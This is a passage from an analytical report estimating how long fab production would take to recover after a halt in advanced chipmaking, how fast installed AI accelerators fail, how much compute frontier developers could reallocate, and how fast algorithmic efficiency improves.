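5. The engineers work out why many of the first chips are faulty.
6. Samsung and others build new fabs, because TSMC's other customers need chips too.

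This estimate is the most useful because it separates the first small output of chips from a return to the previous volume. It assumes that Samsung's factories, engineers and suppliers survive and can still buy tools.

The forecasters doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple for scarce wafers, which was reasonable in 2023 but is less convincing now that AI chips earn so much. AI companies would not need an enormous number of wafers either. In 2025 the four big designers used about as much advanced capacity as the 10% that TSMC does not own. These companies would still have to redesign their chips and find packaging, and according to Stratechery, getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. An emergency would speed up that normal pace, but nobody knows by how much.

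ChinaTalk's discussion is much more pessimistic. Its introduction predicts that world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. In the conversation itself, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association gives a more careful estimate. He says new fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea would take at least a few years, and he calls even that optimistic. For the worst case, in which Taiwan's engineers are also out of reach, his estimate is "a decade behind, at least".

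Breckenfeld's argument is mostly about people. TSMC's strength is largely its ability to get a high share of working chips from very difficult processes, and much of the knowledge this takes is in its engineers' heads. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, keeps its own teams next to TSMC's fabs. Breckenfeld says that a fab built in three years without the Taiwanese engineers would not be running at capacity by then.

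Yadav and Reason cite an estimate that TSMC owns half of all ASML's chipmaking machines, so ASML would have an enormous number to replace if a war destroyed them. ChinaTalk adds that Taiwanese companies dominate several smaller parts of the supply chain, particularly some difficult materials. The 15-year figure depends on those supplies. TSMC makes a little over half of all semiconductors, according to the discussion, so losing it alone could not return the world to the early 2000s. Fabs in other countries would also have to stop or slow down for lack of Taiwanese supplies.

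How long the recovery takes depends heavily on who gets out of Taiwan. Yadav and Reason think an evacuation of key staff is unlikely, because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance and Taiwan would have to hold out long enough to move them. But a few thousand experienced TSMC engineers in Japan, South Korea or Arizona could be enough to shorten the recovery from Breckenfeld's decade to the forecasters' handful of years.

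The pessimistic estimate is also dated, because in 2022 TSMC was still building its first Arizona fab, which is now producing chips. If the plans for American packaging hold and Korean memory keeps arriving, a halt that began in 2030 would still leave every step from wafer to packaged accelerator available outside Taiwan, though at a much smaller scale. For a halt in 2026 or 2027, a reasonable guess is that a small supply of new accelerators would be available within two years and roughly the old volume after four or five, if the engineers, ASML and the main suppliers remain available. If they do not, recovery could plausibly take a decade.

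## How fast installed chips wear out

If it takes four or five years to restore the old volume of production, the chips in data centres on the day of the halt have to last about that long. Estimates of an AI chip's life range from one year to more than nine, partly because people use "lifetime" for four different things:

- *Time to failure* is how long a chip runs before it breaks for good.
- *Time to repair* is how long a machine stays out of service after a fault. Most faults end with the same chip back at work.
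- *Accounting life* is the number of years over which a company spreads the purchase price in its accounts. Nothing happens to the chip when its book value reaches zero.
- *Economic life* ends when it would pay the owner to replace a working chip with a newer one.

A chip can lose almost all its resale value and still work. Nvidia's V100 came out in 2018 at $10,000 and sold second-hand for about $60 in March 2026. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 128 used V100s run for a year, one failed.

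A chip's economic life depends on whether new chips are available to replace it. After a production halt there are no replacements, so the owner keeps an old chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run. This condition is easy to meet, since an H100 rents for about fifteen times the cost of its electricity. Even the V100s meet it. Cao and colleagues estimated their power cost at about 20 cents per million tokens, with a 70-billion-parameter model and American electricity prices, when a commercial provider was charging 88 cents.

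### The dispute over depreciation

Since late 2025, investors have been arguing about accounting life, the number of years over which a company spreads the cost of its hardware. A longer life lowers the yearly cost and raises reported profit. In January 2025, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026).

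In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. They were assuming five or six years of use, while Nvidia was releasing a new design roughly every year. Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers* warned that a competitor with newer chips can offer a faster and cheaper service, and that an owner trying to sell old ones may find everyone else selling too. Princeton CITP doubted that there were enough buyers for used chips.

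Then old chips became more expensive to rent. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on Silicon Data's prices, put the rent of an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from another firm, Ornn Data, that show rents up 35% since January for the H100 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Every model that Ornn tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its value had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years.

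The size of the price increase is uncertain. Silicon Data reported a rise of less than 20% for the newer B200 by August, and Ornn later reported 120%. But both firms found prices rising, as did the companies that rent out chips. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the design came out. This is partly because many old data centres can't power or cool the newest equipment. They were built for about 20 kilowatts per rack, and a rack of Nvidia's newer chips draws 120 to 140.

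The evidence so far is against Burry, but his claim runs to 2028, and a slump in demand for AI could still prove him right. His argument assumes a steady supply of better chips, which a halt would cut off. In 2026, a much milder shortage than a halt would cause was enough to raise the price of six-year-old hardware.

High rents are evidence of demand for working chips, but not of how long the chips will last. CoreWeave's contract is slightly better evidence of durability, since the company presumably expects to deliver, although some of the chips may have been made several years after the design was introduced. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, says that A100s sold six years ago still run at full utilisation. According to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*, her colleague Jensen Huang thinks the cycle people assumed was four years is probably eight or more. Both executives have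 a commercial interest in the chips seeming durable.

### Which faults destroy a chip

An AI server typically holds eight accelerators along with processors, memory, network cards and cables. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs such machines. Each has over 100 replaceable parts, and when one fails, the whole machine stops. Monitoring software takes the machine offline, and a set of stress tests runs for many hours. A diagnostic system then identifies the part most likely to be at fault, and a technician acts on the diagnosis. The machine is then tested again, and the cycle repeats until it passes.

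Often the technician only has to unplug a part and plug it back in. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that this "reseating" solved the problem in 63% of attempts with the operator's own network card and 39% with one bought from a supplier. Technicians swapped the card in only 2.9% and 6.7% of repairs, respectively.

Faults in the accelerator itself are often temporary too. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. The most fragile component was a small control processor, and rebooting the machine cleared its errors. One reboot took 23 hours because the operators let other jobs on the machine finish first. On average, each machine was available 99.5% of the time.

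GPU memory can suffer permanent damage. The chip can replace bad rows of memory with spare ones, and an A100 or H100 can also mark a bad address as unusable. If a GPU keeps running out of spares, operators replace the whole GPU, because they can't easily replace just the memory, which shares a package with the processor.

| Fault | Usual remedy | Is the accelerator lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Software crash or stuck control processor | Restart or reboot | No |
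| Loose part or bad cable | Reseat it or change the cable | No |
| Dead processor, network card or power supply | Swap the part | No, but the whole server waits |
| A few bad rows of memory | The chip switches to spare rows | No |
| Repeated memory failures after the spares run out | Replace the accelerator | Yes |
| Persistent wrong results | Isolate the accelerator and test it | Often |

### Failure rates in real fleets

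The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, its leading model of 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Epoch AI counts 268 GPU-related failures. The job ran on 16,384 H100s, so the failure rate was one for every nine years of GPU operation, or 11 a year for every 100 GPUs.

An interruption is anything that stops the job, including a GPU fault that a reboot fixes, so 11% of the GPUs did not necessarily die each year. Meta's staff had to do significant manual work only three times. That is evidence of good automation, but it doesn't show how many GPUs died, because the software could have been replacing dead GPUs or restarting healthy ones.

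Meta's later figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Problems with the GPUs' memory, arithmetic or temperature caused 214 of the 678 interruptions listed, or about 3.3 a year per 100 GPUs if each server held eight. Another 122 came from devices on the servers' internal connections, including some GPUs, so the true rate could be as high as 5.2.

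The improvement is partly real, since Meta's engineers had fixed several causes of failure. It also reflects their quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs, which kept the same GPUs from interrupting the job again. A few bad machines can cause many interruptions, and just seven servers accounted for 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations.

Cao and colleagues come closest to counting permanent chip failures. Their V100 cluster had 58 incidents in a year, and a reset fixed 50 of them. The other eight each required a new part: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU in total. They report a failure rate of 6.25%, which is all eight parts divided by 128 GPUs. The rate for GPUs alone is 0.8%, but with only one failure, the true rate could easily be 4%. They had also stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones.

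| Fleet | Period | What counts as a failure | Failures per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | GPU fault that interrupts the job | 11 a year |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | Roughly 74 days, inferred from the rates | GPU fault that interrupts the job | 3.3 to 5.2 a year |
| Used V100s, 128 GPUs | 1 year | GPU that needs replacing | 0.8 a year |
| Titan supercomputer, 19,319 GPUs | Within 2012–2019 | First serious memory error or loss of contact | 22 over the whole period |

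*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from an IBM report, which found hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. Even at the lower rate, more than a fifth of the hardware would fail in a year. That is hard to believe as a rate of permanent loss, because other operators can fix many of the faults they see.

The most pessimistic estimate of permanent loss comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, converts into a loss of 30% of computing hardware a year. That rate looks much too high. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of Titan's older batch of GPUs, reports that only 4,220 of 19,319 (about 22%) had a recorded failure. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer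 GPU Failure Data* (2023) found that failures were most common at around 3.5 years, an age by which about 70% of the GPUs would have failed at a loss of 30% a year. The 2.8 years may be an average over only the GPUs that failed.

None of these fleets used Blackwell chips, which would make up most of the stock in a halt that began in 2026. Newer chips aren't always more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as A100s. But failure rates can fall as operators learn to manage new hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta cut the rate of training failures on AMD's MI350X to less than half its early peak.

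### How much of the stock would survive

If the same share of chips is lost every year, the surviving stock is:

S(t) = S₀ × (1 − d)^t

Here S₀ is the stock when new chips stop arriving, d is the yearly attrition, and t is the number of years since then.

| Yearly attrition | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% | 23 years |
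| 6% | 94% | 83% | 73% | 11 years |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 7 years |

A loss of 3% a year is plausible if repairs continue as normal. The 10% row is roughly the annual loss if every GPU fault in the Llama 3 run had permanently disabled a GPU. If the halt also makes repairs harder, 6% is a reasonable middle guess.

If all of the roughly 44 million H100e sold by September 2026 entered service, attrition of 6% a year would leave 32 million after five years. Even attrition of 10% a year would leave 26 million, more than the world had bought by the end of 2025. Attrition matters much less than the missing growth. After one year without new chips, the stock would be at 40% of the level projected by its old trend with no attrition, and at 36% with attrition of 10%.

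The formula's weak point is its constant failure rate, because many chips might instead fail at around the same age. Epoch AI assumes that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. When it tried averages of three and nine years, its estimate of Nvidia's total computing power at the end of 2024 ranged only from about 3 million to 4 million H100e. The range was narrow because the stock was growing so fast that few chips were old enough to fail.

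In a halt, the same assumption about average chip life would strongly affect how much of the stock survives. Given the mix of ages that 2.5-fold yearly growth produces, an average life of five years would leave about 70% of the stock after three years but only a little over a quarter after five. An average life of nine years would leave more than 90% after five years.

Five years is probably too short an estimate of how long the chips last. Epoch AI treats the lifespans implied by its failure data as lower bounds, because many of the failures were not fatal, and the used V100s ran well at an age when most of them should have stopped working. But no large fleet of H100s or Blackwells has reached that age yet. The table is fairly reliable for the first three years but much less so for the fifth.

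### What a halt would do to repairs

Normally an operator with a dead part gets a new one, often from the vendor. After a halt there would be no new accelerators to send, and other parts might be scarce as well. Cao and colleagues' cluster shows how much this could matter. It had 16 servers, each with eight GPUs and two ordinary processors. Suppose its eight dead parts were all in different servers:

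1. With spare parts available for everything except GPUs, the cluster loses one GPU, or 0.8% of its computing power.
2. With no spare parts at all, eight servers stop and the cluster loses half.
3. If the operators *cannibalise* broken servers, they can do much better. The five servers with a dead processor still have five good ones between them, enough for two complete servers. The other three provide the network cards and the GPU that the remaining broken servers need. Thirteen of the 16 run, and the loss is 19%.

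The stripped servers also leave 23 working GPUs as spares for later years. The 19% figure is probably too pessimistic, because the processors that failed were ordinary Intel ones, which Intel could keep making and operators could take from other servers. Such parts would stay on sale under a deliberate ban on AI chips, but a war over Taiwan would make many of them scarce. Owners of large fleets of identical machines would then have an advantage, because they could move parts between them.

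Network equipment rarely fails. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites Alibaba figures showing that each month about 0.06% of the links between servers and switches fail and 0.05% of the switches have a serious error. Both rates are below 1% a year, so a modest reserve would last a long time. Ordinary server memory and cooling caused only four of the 678 interruptions on Salpekar and colleagues' list. The list has no separate entry for power supplies, so it is harder to tell how soon a shortage of them would cause problems.

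Owners might also extend their chips' lives with better cooling or lower power limits, though lower limits would slow the chips. In Titan, GPUs at the top of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, and *SSH-Net* treats location as a stand-in for temperature. Meta currently lets its AMD chips exceed their steady power limit for short periods to gain 3–6% in performance, a gain it could easily give up.

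Owners would also keep unreliable chips that they would now throw away. A GPU that fails once a month can stop a huge training run each time, but it can still be used to answer users' questions. Training can also be made more tolerant of failures. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into groups of GPUs, so that when one GPU fails, the other groups keep training while its group restarts. In their tests with about 98,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. For a job of that size, a developer still using the old method could make up for losing 10% of its chips a year for five years just by changing its software.

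## How much computing power could be moved to frontier AI

Because chips wear out slowly, most of the installed stock would still be working several years into a halt. Frontier developers could keep growing for a while by taking over chips now used for other work, or by reassigning chips within their own fleets. Both happened during the compute shortage of 2026, which gives some idea of how fast such shifts are and what they cost.

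### Who uses the installed chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. It put OpenAI at 10–15% of the compute running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20%. In September it published fuller estimates for each of the five. The shares in this table are those estimates divided by the 12 to 16 million H100e running at the time.

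| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of running stock | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% | Google's chips, less a guess at other uses |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% | A competitor's estimate of its power |
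| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% | Meta's chips, less a guess at other uses |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% | Chip counts for its data centres |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38–51% | |

The top of the range for all five is probably too high. It is based on chips taking two quarters to install, a delay that would also have left Google and Meta with fewer chips running. OpenAI and Anthropic come to 18–24%, slightly more than in May.

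OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the large ones. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Converting that capacity to a chip count assumes that OpenAI added chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia was selling them (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the capacity-based estimate.

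The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it is based on 1.4 gigawatts of power, an number from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI in 2025, yet the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year might explain the gap. A total above 1 million H100e is still plausible, since a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 for Anthropic.

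The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend heavily on guesses about how Google and Meta divide their chips. Google's finance chief says that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. It also guesses that Meta's frontier developers get about half of Meta's compute.

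Much of the rest of Google's and Meta's compute runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google was running about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 that DeepMind did not use, and Meta was running about 0.8 million that its frontier developers did not use. Some of Google's 1.8 million were already used for frontier AI, because Anthropic rents chips from Google.

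Other chips run open-weight models, which anyone can download, or do work in biology and robotics. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on a fleet that may be up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's. OpenAI may not be able to move those chips to research, even though they could be counted as frontier compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably increased their share of the world's running AI computing power in 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each would have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which suggests that their computing power would roughly quadruple again, to a combined total of almost 12 million H100e. If 44 million H100e had been sold by the end of September, about 35–44 million would be running by the end of December, and the two companies would have 27–33% of that. Their spending is also consistent with rapid growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports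 that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### How far the headroom goes

If a group of developers has a share *s* of a stock that has stopped growing, simple arithmetic limits what they can gain:

maximum growth = 1 / s

months of growth at the old rate = 12 × ln(1/s) / ln(4)

OpenAI's fleet grew fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If chip production stopped, a developer with 10% of the world's installed AI chips that kept growing at that rate would have 40% after one year and all of them after 20 months. Five developers with 45% between them could grow only 2.2-fold, even if they took every other AI chip in the world. That is about seven months of growth at the old rate.

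| Who is growing | Share at the halt | Growth if they take everything | Months at 4x a year | Months if they get half of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10% | 10x | 20 | 15 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, about end of 2025 | 20% | 5x | 14 | 10 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, about end of 2026 | 30% | 3.3x | 10 | 7 |
| All five developers | 45% | 2.2x | 7 | 4 |

Chips already sold but not yet running would add another two to four months to the column for taking everything.

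The single developer does so much better because it can take chips from the other four, while those transfers cancel out in the group's total. Headroom could therefore strongly affect which company leads, but do much less to keep the industry's total growing. The transfers still matter for progress because a single company can carry out the largest training run. If OpenAI bought its rivals' capacity, the largest run could keep growing after the five companies' total had stopped, though fewer companies would be looking for new ideas.

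The amount of computing power left to move also shrinks as the leading companies gain share. In a simple example from Epoch AI, the world's stock triples every year, while the top two developers start with 20% of it and quadruple their holdings every year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the stock instead stopped growing when they held 20% and they kept quadrupling, they would have all of it in 14 months. There would therefore probably be less to reallocate after a halt in 2028 than after one in 2026.

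### Moving compute inside a developer's fleet

Developers can also change what their own chips do. The best recent evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to free access. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. In the first half of 2025, serving had taken up to 44%.

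In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and half for R&D. If final training runs still took 10% of R&D spending, as Denain and Wu found for 2024, then about 45% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments and other research, and 5% to the final runs of models it released. Final runs took a higher share at MiniMax, mostly because of a video generator. Without it, MiniMax's share is about 12%.

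If OpenAI stopped serving users altogether, it could double its R&D compute, which equals six months of growth at the rate before the halt. Anthropic could increase its R&D compute by at most half, equal to about three and a half months of growth, because it already devotes two-thirds of its compute to R&D and internal use.

Moving chips from experiments to final training runs offers a bigger increase. A developer that raised final training from 10% to 50% of its R&D compute could train its released models with five times as much computation. But it would have to cut the compute for its other research, which produces better training methods, by 44%.

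Lengthening training runs would provide a smaller gain. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it expects that runs longer than about nine months won't be worthwhile. If the trend continues, frontier runs will take about six and a half months in 2026 and reach nine months around 2027. Extending a 2026 run to nine months would therefore add only about 40% to its computation.

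A halt might make somewhat longer training runs worthwhile. A developer that starts a long run is stuck with the chips and methods it has on the first day. After a halt, no better chips would be coming, so the developer would gain less by waiting to start. Better methods could still make the model outdated before it was finished.

Suppose all five developers split their compute evenly between R&D and serving. If they acquired all the chips they don't already have and stopped serving users, their R&D compute would rise 4.4-fold, equal to 13 months of growth at the pre-halt rate. This is a rough upper limit. If they acquired half of those chips and cut serving from 50% to 30% of their compute, their R&D compute would rise 2.3-fold, equal to seven months of growth. Even this second case is optimistic, and each of these gains can be made only once. The largest training run could grow by more,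 because a developer could also run it for longer and give it a larger share of the R&D chips.

### The shortage of 2026

The AI industry already had to ration computing power in 2026. In June, Epoch AI reported estimates that token supply was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) noted that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic limited how many messages people could send and slowed its service at busy times, even for paying customers. According to AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026), Google told Meta in March that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted for running Gemini models. The shortfall disrupted several of Meta's internal projects, and Meta told its employees to use fewer tokens.

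Anthropic rented a competitor's data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. It holds about 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells, or roughly 280,000 H100e. That is nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes capacity arriving through May and June. Building a new data centre of that size would have taken far longer.

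Getting computing power quickly was expensive. SpaceX's prospectus put Anthropic's price at $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, including some at the newer Colossus 2 site. If the Colossus 2 chips were all Blackwells, that was about $3.30 per H100e-hour. Google later agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. By comparison, three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour in August 2025.

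Part of the difference is a premium for flexibility, since SpaceX's customers can generally leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. But the general rise in rents for old and new chips during 2026 suggests that scarcity also accounts for much of the difference.

Both deals moved chips from one of the five leading developers to another, so neither increased the group's share of the world's stock. They may still have increased the amount of useful work the chips did. According to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026), Elon Musk said his company did not need all its capacity. In a halt, chips that were idle or doing low-value work would be the easiest to move.

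The shortage also gives some evidence of what developers prioritize when they can't serve everyone. Anthropic's spending on serving customers rose 2.3-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its spending on research, training and internal use rose about fivefold. It kept turning customers away even though it was spending far more on research, training and internal use than on serving them. The comparison is imperfect because more efficient software also made each answer cheaper, and some of the internal use was its staff working with Claude. Still, it suggests that a developer would not be quick to cut research to serve more users after a halt.

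### What would slow the transfer

Existing contracts would be an immediate obstacle. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Such commitments help a developer keep the chips it has, but many are for hardware that does not exist yet, including Google chips due between 2028 and 2031. After a halt, nobody could deliver those chips, and Anthropic would have to look for replacements in the installed stock.

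Most of that stock would not come onto the market soon. SemiAnalysis considers five-year contracts typical. If every chip had been leased for five years from the date it entered service, and the stock had grown 2.5-fold a year, only about 1.5% of it would become available in the first year of a halt and about 4% in the second. But some contracts are shorter, and companies such as Google and Meta own much of the hardware they use. A developer needing a lot of compute quickly would mostly have to buy out other customers' contracts or persuade owners to give up their own chips.

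Short contracts carry the opposite risk. After a halt, SpaceX could take Colossus back from Anthropic or charge much more for it. Under the terms that Anthropic disclosed in October, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX told the US financial regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models.

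Frontier developers could afford to outbid many other users. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. However, that analysis dealt with a world in which chip production continued. Bidding for a fixed stock of chips would push rents up further and leave less money for everything else.

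Companies that run recommender systems would be harder to outbid for chips than small AI companies. Meta earns over $200 billion a year from advertising and runs roughly 0.8 million H100e for purposes other than frontier AI, which works out to about $28 of advertising revenue per H100e-hour. This average greatly overstates what Meta would lose by giving up one more chip, because a slightly worse recommender would still sell advertisements. But SemiAnalysis believes adding compute to recommenders still earns a good return. Meta and Google seem more likely to move these chips to their own AI developers than to sell them to OpenAI or Anthropic.

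The chips also have to suit the work. In a large training run, each chip does its part of a step and exchanges results with the others before the next step begins, so slow chips or slow connections delay the whole run. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) suggests that the mix of GPU types at Colossus 1 was a key reason for renting it out. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres.

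Inference avoids most of this trouble. A small group of chips can answer a question, and the next question can go to a different type of chip in another city. Anthropic could therefore use a site that was awkward for training to relieve the limits on its customers. After a halt, developers could do the same on a larger scale by sending users to scattered or older chips and keeping their best clusters for training. Anthropic already divides work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips.

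Final training runs use such a small share of total computing power that a lack of suitable clusters would not be a problem at first, but it would become one for a developer that wanted a run five or ten times larger than its last. Epoch AI mentions training across several clusters as a way to keep making runs larger, but the trouble at Colossus 1 suggests that joining sites built at different times is difficult.

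Cutting off users would also cost a developer much of the income that pays for its chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. If it had halved that service and its revenue had halved too, it would have lost about $8 billion, almost as much as its entire compute bill, and its R&D compute would have grown by only about a fifth. A developer could cut free access first and raise prices to replace some of the lost revenue. But if it depends on customers for money, it could not move most of its serving capacity to research for long.

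In a war, a government might requisition chips instead of leaving them to the highest bidder. American presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put government orders ahead of private ones. Such powers could override contracts and rents, and the government would have few owners to deal with because a few large cloud companies own so much of the stock. Whether frontier AI gained would depend on what the government wanted. Analysing intelligence or defending networks would mostly require inference, leaving fewer chips for research. A government that wanted a more capable model could instead combine the fleets of the five leading developers. At the end of 2025, that would have given a single project 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI had, without taking chips from anyone else.

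## Whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips

Once frontier developers had run out of chips to reassign, they could improve their models only through better software. How much better the models could get depends on how fast software has been improving, and on how much of that improvement came from having more chips.

### Three kinds of progress

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown defined algorithmic progress as a fall in the computation needed to reach a past capability. By 2019, researchers could train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

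Researchers often combine this efficiency with the size of a training run in one number:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training computation

If better methods cut the required operations to a third, efficiency triples, and a training run of the same size has three times as much effective compute. On paper, that is as good as tripling the number of chips. But "algorithmic progress" can mean three different things:

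- *Catch-up progress* makes it cheaper to train a model to a level that another model has already reached.
- *Frontier progress* makes the best model better than older methods could have made it with the same training computation.
- *Inference progress* makes it cheaper to run a model of a given quality.

After a halt, frontier progress would extend the growth buffer, and inference progress would extend the usage buffer. Catch-up progress would mostly help companies with fewer chips to copy what the leaders had already done.

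Catch-up is usually faster than frontier progress. A developer that is behind knows that the goal is reachable and can train its model on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Catch-up is also easier to measure, because both models exist. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to estimate how well old methods would have worked in a training run that never happened.

### Why estimates range from 3x to 60x a year

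The most familiar estimate is that software efficiency improves threefold a year. Anson Ho and other researchers derived it in 2024 from language models published between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pre-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure of capability. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F like this:

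C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing small and large models in the same family, which share methods and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. So after a year of progress, a developer could match an old model with about a sixth of the computation (a reduction by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168)).

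This sixfold estimate is very uncertain, because k comes from only 12 models and a small change in k changes the estimate a lot. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. The full range is from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

The highest estimates appear in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis tracks over time the smallest amount of training computation that any model had needed to reach that score. The median rate of decline is 16x a year, and a weighted average gives 57x. The author's best guess is 20x, with an 80% confidence interval from 2x to 200x.

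These rates are higher partly because they measure catch-up, including distillation and improvements in post-training. They also leave out the computation needed to use the model. MIRI compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training computation. But it generates much more reasoning text before answering, so it takes more computation to run. After a halt, the chips saved in training such a model could easily be needed to run it.

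The results also depend on which models are in the data. MIRI's method gives a decline of about 30,000x a year for an index score of 45, but 2x for a score of 50. The first model in the data to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, although nobody had improved the methods that much in a week. When a critic objected to Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the author removed both. The weighted average fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x.

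Hernandez and Brown's estimate also depends on how difficult the target is. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that choosing an easy target instead of a hard one could change the estimate about tenfold. Early models can reach an easy target by using more computation, so later methods seem like less of an improvement.

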